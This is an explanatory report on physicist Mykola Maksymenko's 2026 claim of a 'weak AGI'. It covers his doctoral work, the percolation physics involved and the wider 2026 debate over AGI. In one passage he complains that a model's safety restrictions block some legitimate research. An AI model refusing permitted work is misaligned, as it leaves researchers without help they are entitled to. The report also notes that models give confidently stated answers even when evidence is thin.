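# A quantum physicist's claim that AGI is here: Mykola Maksymenko's remark and the evidence for it

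## What was said, who said it and when

In mid-2026 Mykola Maksymenko, a quantum physicist and co-founder of the quantum software company Haiqu, told his team that he thought artificial general intelligence (AGI) had arrived. AGI usually means AI that can do all or nearly all the cognitive tasks a human can. He repeated the remark on a technology podcast in late August but qualified it, calling what he had seen "a weak AGI in some sense". The podcast's host, the technology writer John Koetsier, retold the story in September under a headline without the word "weak".

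### The remark

The fullest record is the transcript in Koetsier's *Quantum computing + AI + agents = AGI?* (2026), published with the episode. In it, Maksymenko recalls telling his colleagues at a meeting, "Guys, I think AGI is here." Over a weekend he had gone back to part of his doctoral research that had originally taken him about half a year. An AI agent reconstructed the work and found an error he had overlooked in one formula.

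The remark occurs twice in the episode. It first plays as a one-sentence teaser at the start, where it sounds like a flat announcement. In the full conversation, it is a reply to Koetsier. Maksymenko had just described the combination of AI and quantum computing as self-accelerating, and Koetsier said this reminded him of a recent statement by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that the world is already in "the singularity", a supposed point at which technological progress begins to accelerate itself. Koetsier admitted he had rolled his eyes at Altman. Maksymenko answered with the story of the meeting and the doctoral work. Within a few sentences he added reservations, saying that such systems are powerful if the user prompts them correctly and supplies expertise and guidance, and that they are "probably not completely self-consistent".

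In the interview, Maksymenko qualified the claim with the word "weak". The only account of the meeting is his own, from memory, so it is harder to know whether he used the word there or added it only when he told the story to a stranger.

### The terms

AGI has no agreed definition or test. IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* describes it as broad, human-level capability across tasks, which leaves open how many tasks a system must do, how well it must do them and how much help it may have. Fortune (2026) reported that in March 2026 researchers at Google's AI laboratory DeepMind were offering a $200,000 prize pool to outsiders who could help build evaluations for five mental faculties that existing tests measure badly. Whether AGI has arrived therefore depends partly on the definition used, and Maksymenko did not give his.

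"Weak AGI" is Maksymenko's own label and has no fixed technical sense. It differs from the older term "weak AI", which philosophers contrast with "strong AI", meaning a machine with consciousness or a real mind. Maksymenko was talking about reliability and the need for an expert operator, and did not mention consciousness.

The systems he had in mind are built on language models. A language model is a neural network that has learned from an enormous quantity of text to predict what comes next, which lets it answer questions, write programs and work through calculations. On its own, it only produces text. An agent is a language model that plans steps towards a goal, uses tools, runs code and uses the results to decide what to do next. Such systems are called "agentic AI", the phrase Maksymenko used for whatever redid his doctoral work.

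The software that turns a bare model into a working agent is called the harness. It gives the model its tools, memory and instructions and controls the order in which it works. The harness can greatly affect an agent's results. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) cites a case from September 2026, when the testing organisation ARC Prize tried OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive environments in which an agent must work out the goal without written instructions. The model scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's standard harness and 99.9% with an adapter that kept its reasoning from one request to the next. A report that "an AI" did something is therefore incomplete unless it identifies both the model and the harness.

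### The dates

Koetsier published the episode on 28 August 2026, a few minutes after midnight Universal Time, but probably recorded it about a month earlier. In it, he mentions that he reported "literally yesterday" on a D-Wave quantum computer that had cut a network-optimisation task at the telephone company AT&T from about an hour to about 15 seconds. *D-Wave and AT&T Explore Quantum Computing Applications in Network Operations* (Ur Rehman, 2026) gave the same figures on 27 July. If Koetsier covered the news promptly, he and Maksymenko talked at the end of July. Maksymenko says the meeting took place "a couple of months back", which would put it around late May or June, though the phrase is loose and the date could be off by a few weeks either way.

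The remark can be dated only approximately, but it came before the better-known announcements of September 2026, when Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker NVIDIA, declared that AGI had arrived and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said much the same. Both were responding to GPT-6 Astra. Because Maksymenko spoke earlier, he was not echoing them, and the agent that impressed him must have run on an earlier model. His remark probably came only a few weeks after the launch of a product that he had helped to build and was promoting.

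### Maksymenko and Haiqu

Maksymenko holds a doctorate in theoretical physics and a master's degree in technology management, according to *Микола Максименко*, his profile on the Ukrainian Catholic University website. He did research at Germany's Max Planck Society and at the Weizmann Institute of Science in Israel, then spent more than seven years leading research and development at the consultancy SoftServe, where he built the global R&D department. He is now chief technology officer of Haiqu, which he described on the podcast as a return to his roots.

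Maksymenko met his co-founder, the Stanford-trained engineer Richard Givhan, at the Creative Destruction Lab, a start-up programme in Toronto with a stream for quantum technology. The two won a hackathon there and decided to start a business, as Maksymenko recalled in The Quantum Insider's *Thoughts from Haiqu Co-founder Mykola Maksymenko On Quantum Computing’s Future Trajectory*. That was in 2022, and Givhan became chief executive.

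A quantum computer calculates with qubits, its counterpart to the bits of an ordinary computer. A bit is either 0 or 1, but a qubit can be in a combination of the two, which allows a much shorter calculation for certain problems. Most qubits in present machines are physical qubits, which are single devices. Heat, stray fields and neighbouring qubits easily disturb them, and this disturbance, called noise, builds up as a program runs until the answer is lost. A logical qubit spreads the information of one qubit over many physical ones so that the machine can detect and correct errors. Maksymenko told Koetsier that machines with hundreds of logical qubits would be very useful, "but we are not there yet". The chip or device that runs a quantum program is called a quantum processing unit, or QPU. Most researchers rent time on one over the internet, often at considerable expense.

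Haiqu aims to get more out of existing noisy quantum computers. Its original product is middleware, software that sits between a user's program and the QPU and reworks the program so that it needs fewer operations and suffers less from noise. Haiqu (2023) announced a first investment of $4 million in June 2023, and The Quantum Insider's *Haiqu Raises $11 Million in Seed Round* (2026) reported a second, larger round, led by Primary Venture Partners, in January 2026. Scroll.media's *Ukrainian-Canadian Quantum Startup Haiqu Raises $11M in Seed Round* reports that Haiqu had raised $5.8 million before that round, which would bring the total to nearly $17 million, a tiny sum by the standards of AI companies. The Quantum Insider lists Haiqu as having 11 to 50 employees.

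On 6 May 2026 Haiqu launched the product relevant to the AGI remark, an "Agentic Quantum Operating System" (HaiquOS), which adds AI agents to the company's older middleware (Haiqu, 2026). A user asks a question in ordinary language, and the agents help turn it into an experiment that a QPU can run. The consultancies Capgemini and Deloitte were among the first to get access. In July Haiqu hired Denise Ruffner to lead its worldwide sales. She had held senior commercial posts in quantum computing at IBM and IonQ. Haiqu was also offering scientific teams a free trial version at the time (Haiqu, 2026).

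Maksymenko sells the kind of system he praises. When HaiquOS came out, he promoted it, in remarks that appear in dev.ua's *Months of work now take days*, as a tool he had badly missed as a researcher. He claimed that work that might take a strong PhD researcher months now took days. In the story about his doctoral work, he makes the same claim with himself as the researcher. The story may still be true, and few people are better placed to judge whether a correction to his own formula is right. But he had good reason to pick a striking example, and he did not say which calculation the agent had redone or what the error was, so listeners cannot check it.

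### What changed in the retelling

Koetsier returned to the subject on 10 September in *A Quantum Physicist Told His Team ‘I Think AGI Is Here.’*, a short article on his own website that refers readers to Forbes, where he also writes, for the full story. Some details had changed by then, and others had already changed during the interview, between Maksymenko's answers and Koetsier's follow-up questions.

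| | Maksymenko, interview | Koetsier, interview | Koetsier, September article |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time the doctoral work first took | about half a year | a year and a half | half a year |
| Time it took with the agent | "over the weekend"; later, "a week" | hours | a single weekend |
| Source of the genome work | Oxford | Harvard | no institution |
| Strength of the claim | "weak AGI in some sense" | no comment | "weak" in the text, missing from the headline |

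The genome work in the table is a side project in which Maksymenko used Haiqu's system to imitate other scientists' loading of a genome onto a quantum computer. Those scientists were more likely at Oxford than Harvard, since he called the Oxford team friends, while Koetsier mentioned Harvard only in passing in a question about something else. Maksymenko did not correct him on that, or on the "year and a half" and the "hours", though he replied with a more modest estimate of his own, from half a year to a week. It is not quite clear whether that estimate was for the doctoral project in particular or for his work in general. The September article's "single weekend" therefore fairly reflects what he first said, but is a generous reading of the interview as a whole.

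In the article, Koetsier also writes that a simulation that once cost $30,000 now costs $25, a claim Maksymenko did not make on the podcast. The figures match those in Haiqu's May launch announcement, where they describe the company's own tests. They appear in the article directly after the doctoral work and AGI, but they are prices for running a program on a quantum computer and are unrelated to either.

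In the original account, Maksymenko does not say which AI system reconstructed his doctoral work, and that omission matters more than any of these discrepancies. He credits "agentic AI" without naming a language model or a Haiqu product. The only model he mentions anywhere in the interview is "Fable", presumably Anthropic's Claude Fable, and he brings it up only to complain that its safety restrictions block some legitimate research. He says outright that he used Haiqu's agentic system for the genome project, and towards the end he adds that "a lot of these results" would have been impossible without the company's operating system, but he does not say whether the doctoral work was one of them. The September article goes straight from the weekend's discovery to a description of Haiqu's technology, so most readers will assume that the technology produced the discovery. That may be true, but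 a general-purpose agent that anyone can subscribe to might also have done the job, in which case the anecdote would be evidence about AI models and hardly any about Haiqu.

The role of quantum computing is just as unclear. The podcast episode's title is a question about whether AI, agents and quantum computing add up to AGI. But Maksymenko doesn't mention a quantum computer in the story that led him to use the term. In that story, an agent re-derived a piece of theoretical physics and caught a mistake, work an ordinary computer can do.

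Maksymenko and his colleagues were more exact in an October paper, *Demonstration of a Structured Agentic Workflow for Applied Quantum Computing Research* (Dulal, Grandadam and colleagues, 2026), on which he is the last author. They state that their research system ran on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 in the harness Claude Code, and they include the instructions they gave to the agents they compared it with. The paper deals with a chemistry problem and does not fill in the missing details of the weekend in question.

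The remark seems to have received almost no attention outside Koetsier's own pages. No published response from another physicist or an AI researcher has come to light, although there may have been some discussion on social media. The timing probably did not help, because on the day Koetsier's article appeared, the AGI Society published its examination of the same claim made by Huang and Brockman, who run far larger companies and were speaking about a newly released model.

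## Maksymenko's case for a "weak AGI"

Maksymenko never laid out his case as a single argument. It lies scattered through his answers to Koetsier, partly before the remark about AGI and partly well after it. Put in order, and in its strongest form, it runs as follows:

1. An AI agent redid expert research, a piece of his doctoral work that had taken him about half a year.
2. In doing so, the agent found an error in one formula that he had overlooked.
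3. Similar tools worked in fields their users did not know. Maksymenko imitated a genome experiment with no background in genomics, and one of Haiqu's partners was making progress in an unfamiliar domain.
4. The tools also teach. They can show newcomers what to focus on and which papers to read, so that people learn a field while working in it.
5. Something general is therefore already usable, even if it is imperfect.

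In this argument, the doctoral work is evidence of depth and the genome project is evidence of breadth. Scientific software has long done single expert jobs very well, but a program that solves the equations of a magnet is no use to a geneticist. The systems Maksymenko describes take instructions in ordinary language and can move from one subject to another without anyone rebuilding them. He also said that agents sometimes find uses for Haiqu's lower-level software that its makers had not intended, which a tool that only followed a script could not do. The partner's project is weaker evidence than it sounds, because Maksymenko said it had not yet produced a result.

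### The conditions

Maksymenko used "weak" to mean that the system needs correct prompting and expert guidance and is probably not fully self-consistent. He was qualifying its independence and reliability, but not its breadth. The system he described falls short of AGI under any definition that requires a system to work on its own.

He did not explain what he meant by "self-consistent". To a physicist, a calculation is self-consistent when its result agrees with the assumptions that went into it. In their October paper, Dulal and colleagues use a similar phrase, "global consistency", for whole research projects, meaning that every modelling choice and approximation has to fit the others and the original question. They argue that this is often harder than any of the individual tasks. When an AI system fails at it, the code still runs and the analysis still sounds confident, but the result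 is scientifically worthless. Their remedy is to have a human researcher approve the plan before any agent writes code, and then to turn the plan into fixed tests that the code must pass. If Maksymenko already had this in mind in the summer, his reservation was serious, because it means an agent can do each step of a project competently and still get the project wrong.

The conditions seem to conflict with what he said about newcomers. He told Koetsier that people no longer need deep expertise in a domain to start working in it, but also that frontier results come "with the supervision of expert scientists". Both can be true, because an agent may help a novice get far before anyone has to judge the outcome. But both parts of his evidence have weaknesses. In his own branch of physics, Maksymenko could recognise a real mistake, but he was also unusually well qualified to steer the agent towards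 it. In genomics he could do little steering, but was badly placed to notice subtle errors in the output. The claim about teaching has a similar weakness, because a beginner cannot easily tell a good lesson from a bad one delivered confidently.

### Why the error is the strongest premise

Papers from Maksymenko's doctoral years have been free to read online for more than a decade, so a language model could have seen them in training, or an agent with web access could have looked them up. It might then have produced a fluent retelling that a busy reader would take for a fresh derivation. But an agent that only repeated the published text would have repeated the mistake too. To get the right answer where the text is wrong, an agent needs another route to it, and the obvious one is to work it out. This reasoning assumes that the mistake was in the material the agent had, which Maksymenko did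 not say.

Better-documented work makes his story believable. In *Towards grounded autonomous research*, Huang (2026) gave an agent 111 published computational physics papers, one at a time, and told it to reproduce their calculations. The agent ran on Claude Opus 4.6, a model available before Maksymenko's weekend. The instructions did not ask for criticism, but the agent raised at least one substantive concern about the methods in roughly 42% of the papers. It raised 88 concerns in all, 86 of them only after running a calculation. These most often arose when the calculation succeeded but its result disagreed with the paper. The other two concerns came from reading alone. One was caused by a corrupted file, and the other correctly identified an energy thousands of times too large to be physically possible.

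The agent's concerns are not proven errors, and they varied from run to run. When Huang reran the agent on 12 of the papers on a second machine, the two runs raised overlapping types of concern for only seven. Still, the pattern fits Maksymenko's account well. An agent that recalculates a piece of physics will quite often find something the authors missed, while one that only reads the paper almost never will.

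Huang also ran a test closer to the doctoral story, in which an agent examined a single paper in depth. In that paper, Pizzi and colleagues (2016) had argued that single layers of arsenic or antimony could make very small, fast transistors. The agent did not work unaided here either, because a human first repaired an outdated simulation program for it to use. It raised 14 concerns, including the two that most damaged the claim for the smallest devices. The journal's referees had raised 21 before publication but missed both of these. One was that Pizzi and colleagues had set the electrical resistance at the contacts to zero. With any realistic value, the claimed performance at a gate length of 5 nanometres disappears.

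A disagreement between an agent and a paper also does not show which of them is wrong. An agent that changed the model halfway through without saying so would disagree with a correct formula. In one of Huang's cases, the agent calculated an energy splitting of 429 thousandths of an electronvolt for a single layer of tungsten disulphide, where the paper had 571. The agent was almost certainly right, because its method matched the same paper's value for a related material to within 2%, and experiments on tungsten disulphide give 400 to 410. In the doctoral story, the only check was Maksymenko's own judgement. He called it a bug in his formula, so he evidently accepted the correction.

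### The physics of the doctoral work

Maksymenko has not said which part of his doctorate the agent redid or which formula was wrong, but his publications identify the subject. *Strongly correlated flat-band systems* (Derzhko, Richter and Maksymenko, 2015) cites his 2012 thesis, written at the Institute for Condensed Matter Physics in Lviv, as one of four references on a problem called Pauli-correlated percolation. The main published account of that problem is *Flat-Band Ferromagnetism as a Pauli-Correlated Percolation Problem* (Maksymenko, Honecker and colleagues, 2012). The doctorate may well have covered more. He also co-wrote *Low-temperature properties of the Hubbard model on highly frustrated one-dimensional lattices* (2009), which supplied a method that the 2012 paper uses, and he published work on related magnetic systems in 2011. Any of these projects could have taken half a year.

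All of them concern how electrons behave together in a crystal. Each electron has a spin, a tiny magnetic moment that points either up or down when measured. In a ferromagnet such as iron, a large share of the spins point the same way. Physicists often study this with the Hubbard model, in which electrons hop between the sites of a lattice, and putting two on the same site raises the energy because they repel each other. The model looks simple, but it has exact solutions only in special cases.

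One special case is a lattice with a flat band. An electron's energy normally depends on how it moves through the crystal, but in a flat band the energy is the same for every state of motion. Interference can then confine an electron to a small region called a trap. The lattice in the 2012 paper is a square grid with an extra site on each link between neighbouring grid points. A trapped electron occupies one grid point, where its wave has amplitude −2, and the four link sites around it, where the amplitude is +1. It could escape to the next grid point by hopping directly from the central one, with strength *t*, or from the link site in between, with strength 2*t*. These routes contribute −2*t* and +2*t*, so they cancel and the electron cannot leave.

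Neighbouring traps share a link site, where an electron from each could meet and incur the energy penalty. If their joint spin state is symmetric, meaning that it stays the same when the two electrons swap places, the Pauli exclusion principle makes the probability of finding both on one site zero. A connected cluster of filled traps therefore has its lowest energy when all the spins line up, which makes the cluster a small magnet. Aligning the spins of electrons in traps that do not touch does not lower the energy.

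This turns a hard problem about magnetism into one about geometry. If electrons fill the traps at random, at what density does a single cluster contain a sizeable share of them all? Mathematicians call the appearance of such a cluster percolation, and on a square grid it happens when about 59.3% of the places are full. In the magnetic version, some arrangements count for more than others. A cluster of *n* electrons has *n* + 1 lowest-energy spin states, whereas *n* isolated electrons have 2ⁿ, which is far more when *n* is large. Arrangements that keep electrons apart therefore carry more weight, which makes big clusters less likely.

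Maksymenko and colleagues solved the one-dimensional version of this problem exactly and simulated the two-dimensional one on grids of up to 270 by 270 traps. In two dimensions, they found that the material stays non-magnetic beyond the usual 59.3%. As the supply of electrons increases further, the density jumps from about 63% to about 75%, and a magnet appears. *Reversible first-order transition in Pauli percolation* (Maksymenko, Moessner and Shtengel, 2014) later showed analytically that such a transition can be a sudden jump. An agent with an ordinary computer could plausibly redo this mixture of algebra and programming.

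At least some of the published formulas hold up. For the one-dimensional case, the 2012 paper gives the number of clusters of *n* electrons, per trap, as

4(1 − *p*)³/(2 − *p*)² × (*n* + 1) × [*p*/(2 − *p*)]ⁿ,

where *p* is the fraction of traps that are full. Multiplying this by *n* and adding up all the sizes should give back *p*, because every electron belongs to exactly one cluster, and it does. The same formula also leads to the paper's separate expression for the total magnetic moment. If the agent's discovery came from this part of the doctorate, the mistake was in some other formula, perhaps one in the thesis or in unpublished notes.

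### How recalculation exposes a wrong formula

This example is an illustration, not Maksymenko's actual error. Suppose a researcher wants a formula for the number of lowest-energy states and assumes that every trapped electron can point up or down freely. Then *n* electrons contribute a factor of 2ⁿ wherever they are. For two electrons in neighbouring traps, the formula gives four states: both up, both down, and two with one up and the other down.

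An exact calculation gives three. The states with both spins up and both spins down are symmetric, so they have no extra energy. The two mixed states combine into a symmetric state, their sum, and an antisymmetric state, their difference. In the antisymmetric state the electrons can meet on the shared site, so the repulsion raises its energy and it is not counted. The same reasoning works for larger clusters. The symmetric states of *n* spins differ only in how many spins point up, from none to all *n*, so there are *n* + 1 of them.

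An agent that checked only the algebra of the faulty formula might find nothing wrong, because the algebra can be correct even when it starts from a bad assumption. A more careful agent would test the formula on cases small enough to calculate in full. It would write a short program that lists every way of placing the electrons on a small lattice, builds the matrix that describes their energies (the Hamiltonian), finds the lowest energy and counts the states that have it. Physicists call this exact diagonalisation. Two electrons on a lattice with eight traps (24 sites) can be arranged in only 1,128 ways, counting their spins, so a laptop can easily do the calculation.

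Maksymenko and colleagues did this check themselves in 2012. The last column below gives their results for eight traps on a lattice whose edges wrap around, so that each trap has four neighbours.

| Electrons | Ways to choose the traps | Faulty count, using 2ⁿ | Correct count, using *n* + 1 for each cluster | Exact diagonalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| 2 | 28 | 112 | 96 | 96 |
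| 3 | 56 | 448 | 256 | 256 |
| 4 | 70 | 1,120 | 372 | 372 |
| 5 | 56 | 1,792 | 336 | 336 |

With one electron, both formulas give 16, so testing that case would not reveal the error. They differ with two electrons. Of the 28 possible pairs of traps, 16 touch and 12 do not. The touching pairs have three states each and the others four, which makes 48 + 48 = 96. The faulty formula gives every pair four states, for a total of 112. The excess of 16 equals the number of touching pairs, which suggests that the formula counts one state too many whenever two electrons are neighbours. An agent could then identify the extra state as the antisymmetric one and replace 2ⁿ with *n* + 1. The next rows of the table would confirm the correction.

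Maksymenko is unlikely to have overlooked a mistake this crude. If every electron contributed a factor of two wherever it sat, all arrangements of the same number of electrons would have equal weight. The problem would then reduce to ordinary percolation, and there would have been no new kind of percolation to write about. A wrong factor in one term of a long derivation is more plausible, and it could go unnoticed for years if nobody had a reason to revisit the term. Comparison with small exact cases would expose it in the same way, if the term affected a case small enough to calculate.

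However, an agent might not have needed to recalculate anything to find the bug. Derzhko and colleagues reviewed the whole field again in 2015, after the doctorate, and other physicists have since applied the percolation picture to more complicated materials, as in *Multi-orbital Flat Band Ferromagnetism with a Provable Percolation Representation* (2020). If a later publication contained the correct formula, an agent could have found the bug by noticing that the two texts disagreed. That would still have been useful to Maksymenko, but it is closer to proofreading than to research, and the error would be much weaker evidence for his claim.

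### What is missing from the public record

Maksymenko has not published the prompts he gave the agent or the logs of what it did, so readers cannot tell how much help it had. Asking an agent to reproduce a thesis chapter from its opening assumptions is a much harder test than asking it to recheck a particular equation. The amount of help matters because his claim is conditional on correct prompting and expert guidance.

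The logs would show whether the agent ran small cases, rederived the formula or found a corrected version online, and how many false alarms it raised first. An agent that reported twenty supposed errors, of which Maksymenko recognised one as real, would be helpful but would hardly suggest AGI. Huang restricted the 111-paper study to open-access papers and open-source software so that every input, output and trace could be public.

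Because the model and harness are unnamed, nobody can repeat the attempt on the same system either. When Haiqu launched its agentic system in May, the physics demonstrations it described did not include the doctoral work, though the weekend in question may have come after the launch. Those demonstrations were simulations of an impurity in a metal and of neutrons scattering off magnetic materials.

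The corrected formula would be the most useful of the missing items and probably the easiest to release. Given the old and new versions, another physicist could check within hours whether the agent was right, and whether the mistake changed any result or was only a slip in the writing. The work is more than ten years old and at least its main results have long been public, so commercial secrecy is unlikely to be why the formula hasn't been released, and perhaps nobody has asked him for it.

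## Whether AGI has arrived: the opposing answers

The most prominent academic argument that AGI already exists appeared in *Nature* in February 2026, a few months before Maksymenko spoke to his team. Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, whose fields at the University of California San Diego span philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and cognitive science, argued that the leading language models were already generally intelligent by any reasonable standard. They also argued that people who deny this expect more of computers than of other people.

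### The argument in *Nature*

Chen and colleagues start from a common informal definition of general intelligence as the ability to do almost all the cognitive tasks that a human can. They look for both breadth (ability in several domains, such as mathematics, language, science and practical reasoning) and depth (strong performance within each). According to Erika Johnson, who described the article for the University of California, they reject four other requirements. The system need not be perfect, since experts err even in their own fields. It also need not master every subject, work the way a human brain does, or surpass humans, which would make it a superintelligence.

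Much depends on whether AGI requires mastery of every human task. On a strict reading, "all the tasks a human can do" covers everything that any human can do, including proving theorems, reading Sanskrit and composing fugues. No one person could do all of this, yet nearly everyone agrees that individual people have general intelligence. Chen and colleagues conclude that the strict reading must be wrong and that the fair comparison is with one competent person. A language model does well in that comparison because it knows more subjects than any person does.

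Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the level of the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges text with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. In March 2025, other researchers at San Diego found that judges took OpenAI's GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real humans. The second tier is expert performance, which includes gold-medal results at academic olympiads and doctoral-level problem solving in several fields. The top tier is revolutionary scientific discovery. They say the leading models have reached the first two tiers, and they do not require the third because hardly any humans reach it.

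Chen and colleagues answer most objections by comparing models with people. To the objection that models state falsehoods confidently, they reply that people also have false memories and defend them. Models need far more examples than a child does, but Chen and colleagues argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level plays as well as one who took a year. They also argue that intelligence does not require a body, since people would call an alien intelligent even if it only ever spoke to them by radio. To the objection that models do not set their own goals, they answer that the Oracle of Delphi, understood as a source of accurate answers, would be intelligent even if it spoke only when asked.

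Philosophers disputed several of these replies in the comments on *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, a post on the philosophy news site Daily Nous. Tim Maudlin revived an old thought experiment about an enormous table that lists a suitable answer to every possible typed question. Such a table would pass any test conducted through a keyboard, but nobody would call it intelligent, so intelligence cannot consist of giving good answers. Chen and colleagues say that we judge other people by their behaviour alone, but Maudlin replied that we also know other people have brains like our own, and that this is proper evidence rather than prejudice.

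Daniel Story found an inconsistency in how Chen and colleagues treat the human standard. They define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call that standard a bias when critics mention tasks that involve moving a body. Will Conner thought the Oracle comparison was too quick. Some experts say general intelligence requires forming new goals in new situations and pursuing them flexibly. This is in serious dispute, but asserting that an oracle would count does not answer them.

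Maudlin's objection is a good one if the question is whether a machine understands. It matters less to a physicist who wants to know whether a machine can find the mistake in a derivation. Conner's objection is harder to dismiss, because the amount of direction an agent needs affects how useful it is in a laboratory, whether or not it understands.

### What Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman meant

Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive at the time, said in March 2026 and again in September that AGI had arrived. In March he was answering the podcaster Lex Fridman, whose test was whether an AI could start a technology company and grow it to a value of $1 billion. Huang said this was already possible, and added that Fridman had not required the company to stay that valuable. According to R&D World, he had in mind an app that goes viral for a while and then fades. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia’s Jensen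 Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI’*, notes that later in the same conversation Huang put the chance of 100,000 AI agents building another NVIDIA at zero.

That is a poor definition of general intelligence. A narrow program could pass with one lucky product, while almost every human being would fail.

In September, Huang gave no definition of AGI. *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that his post of 6 September said AGI had arrived with GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI had trained on 100,000 NVIDIA chips. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of language models, asked whether Huang had a financial reason to say so. In a reply quoted in Forrester's *AGI Has Arrived, But It’s Just Barely Competent*, Marcus also complained that the post contained "no evidence and no definitions".

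Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, has been more careful. In the spring of 2026 he described himself as "70 to 80% there". He expected AGI within a couple of years and said it would still be "jagged", meaning superb at some things and oddly bad at others, but at least adequate at almost any intellectual task people do on a computer. This definition is usable, and it is demanding because it judges a system by the tasks it does worst.

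By September Brockman had grown more confident and less specific. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, recorded before the launch, he called AGI a "blurry thing" and thought that the previous model, Astra or the next one would cross most people's threshold for it. According to Axios (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, he told reporters at the launch briefing on 3 September that he personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI, but he left users to decide whether Astra qualified. He never applied the definition in OpenAI's 2018 charter, which describes AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Rebecca Johnson, an AI governance specialist at the University of Sydney, told Information Age that the claims about Astra have serious flaws when judged by OpenAI's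 own definitions.

Brockman's interviewer suggested that AGI might instead require the ability to keep learning from experience, as people do, whereas a language model stops learning when its training ends. Brockman thought that if a system adapts to its user and remembers what it needs, it does not matter whether it changes internally or just writes things down. He added that written notes had worked far better than anyone expected two years earlier. Several of the people who think AGI has not arrived disagree with him on this point.

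### The case that it has not

Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and is now chief scientist of its parent company, Alphabet, uses a stricter standard. In a *Wall Street Journal* profile of October 2026, reprinted in Mint as *Why AI's deepest mind believes the world is about to change radically*, he describes AGI as a system with the full cognitive range of the human brain. A system that lacks even one of the brain's abilities doesn't qualify, however brilliant it is at the others. This standard is sensible, because an employee who could solve any equation but remembered nothing from one day to the next would need constant help from a colleague, and nobody would call that person a general replacement for anyone.

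Hassabis thinks AI still lacks several abilities. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* lists those he named in April 2026: learning continually from new experience, retaining important information over long tasks, and reasoning consistently. A model may solve a hard mathematical problem and then make an elementary mistake. He still expects AGI soon. In December 2025 he thought it could be five to ten years away, and by October 2026 he was saying two to three.

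He has also proposed a test based on Einstein's work, though reports of it differ. In *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, Kanchwala writes that researchers would train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it could derive general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. Exame's *Demis Hassabis prevê IA com capacidades humanas em dois a três anos* (2026) says the system would start from the knowledge of 1901 and work towards Einstein's discoveries of 1905. Any current model has been trained on countless explanations of relativity and can repeat them, so asking it to derive the theory would show little. With either cut-off, the system would have to make the discovery itself.

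The 1911 version is hard but not absurd, because most of what general relativity required was already known. Einstein had published special relativity and had noticed that a person in a closed box cannot tell gravity from acceleration. Mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. Astronomers knew that Mercury's orbit drifted slightly more than Newton's theory predicted. Einstein still had to treat gravity as a curvature of space and time and find equations connecting that curvature with matter, which took him until late 1915.

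Chen and colleagues would object that almost every physicist in 1911 would have failed the same test. Hassabis can answer that his standard is what the human brain is capable of, and that one human brain passed it. They disagree about whether "human-level" means the level of a competent individual or the best any human has achieved, and no experiment can settle that.

Shane Legg, another DeepMind co-founder, suggested the name "artificial general intelligence" in the early 2000s, unaware that someone had used it in 1997. He sets a lower standard than Hassabis, requiring only an artificial agent that can do the kinds of cognitive things people can typically do. In November 2026 he used the phrase "Minimal AGI" for this. The business magazine Inc. Russia reported that he had raised his estimate of the chance that it comes before 2028 from 50% to 65%, which implies that he does not think it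 has already arrived. Legg's doubt is a bigger problem for Brockman than Hassabis's is, because Legg has a modest standard and is optimistic about progress. But if Legg is right about the timing, he and Brockman probably disagree by no more than a year or two.

Marcus rejects the idea that the field is close to AGI. With Walter Quattrociocchi and Valerio Capraro, he published a short reply to Chen and colleagues in *Nature* and a longer one online. The longer one, *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, accuses Chen and colleagues of confusing success on tests with general intelligence. A company can train a model on material that closely resembles a test, and the model may then do badly on real work that differs only slightly. The paper also argues that similar behaviour can have quite different causes. Psychologists once trained pigeons to distinguish photographs with people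 in them from photographs without. The birds succeeded even on new pictures, but nobody concluded that they could reason.

Their best evidence is an experiment in which people and language models judged the reliability of news sources under the same conditions. People and models often reached the same verdict. But when the evidence was thin or contradictory, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident answers even when the material included warnings about the uncertainty. This matters for anyone who uses a model to check a formula, because the model can report an error that isn't there as confidently as a real one.

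Some of what Marcus said is now out of date. He and his co-authors played down AI proofs as solutions to isolated and sometimes merely neglected problems. In November 2026, as Inc. Russia reported, the mathematician Levent Alpöge and Anthropic's model Claude produced a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis, one of the most famous problems in mathematics, which dates from 1859. Marcus and his co-authors also said that models struggle with long tasks, but models now manage much longer ones. In an October 2025 lecture, Marcus argued that ever larger training runs were ceasing to produce worthwhile gains and cited GPT-5 as a disappointment. OpenAI's largest run so far then produced Astra, which did far better than its predecessors.

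Other objections still hold. Quattrociocchi and colleagues point out that current systems have no lasting goals of their own and rely on people to set their tasks, evaluate the results and correct them. Maksymenko, who thinks a kind of AGI is here, says much the same about the agents he uses.

Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the AI institute at the University of New South Wales, said he would eat his hat if nobody found something trivial that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot. The economist Basil Halperin of the University of Virginia ran into this kind of problem with an earlier model, GPT-5.6, when he asked it to move his old music playlists from iTunes to Spotify. It succeeded, but he had to supervise it for three hours.

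Halperin also looks for signs of AGI in interest rates. If investors expected AI to make the economy grow much faster, they would have less reason to save for a richer future and more reason to borrow, so interest rates after inflation should rise. His rule of thumb is that each extra percentage point of growth raises these rates by about one point. Forecasts of 10% growth would therefore imply rates near 10%, far above current market rates. Roytburg reports a study by two Massachusetts Institute of Technology economists that found long-term US government bond yields have on average fallen slightly around major model releases. This is decent evidence that investors do not expect AI to transform the economy soon. It is weaker evidence about AGI, because a capable technology can take decades to change an economy, and Chen and colleagues deny that profitability has anything to do with intelligence.

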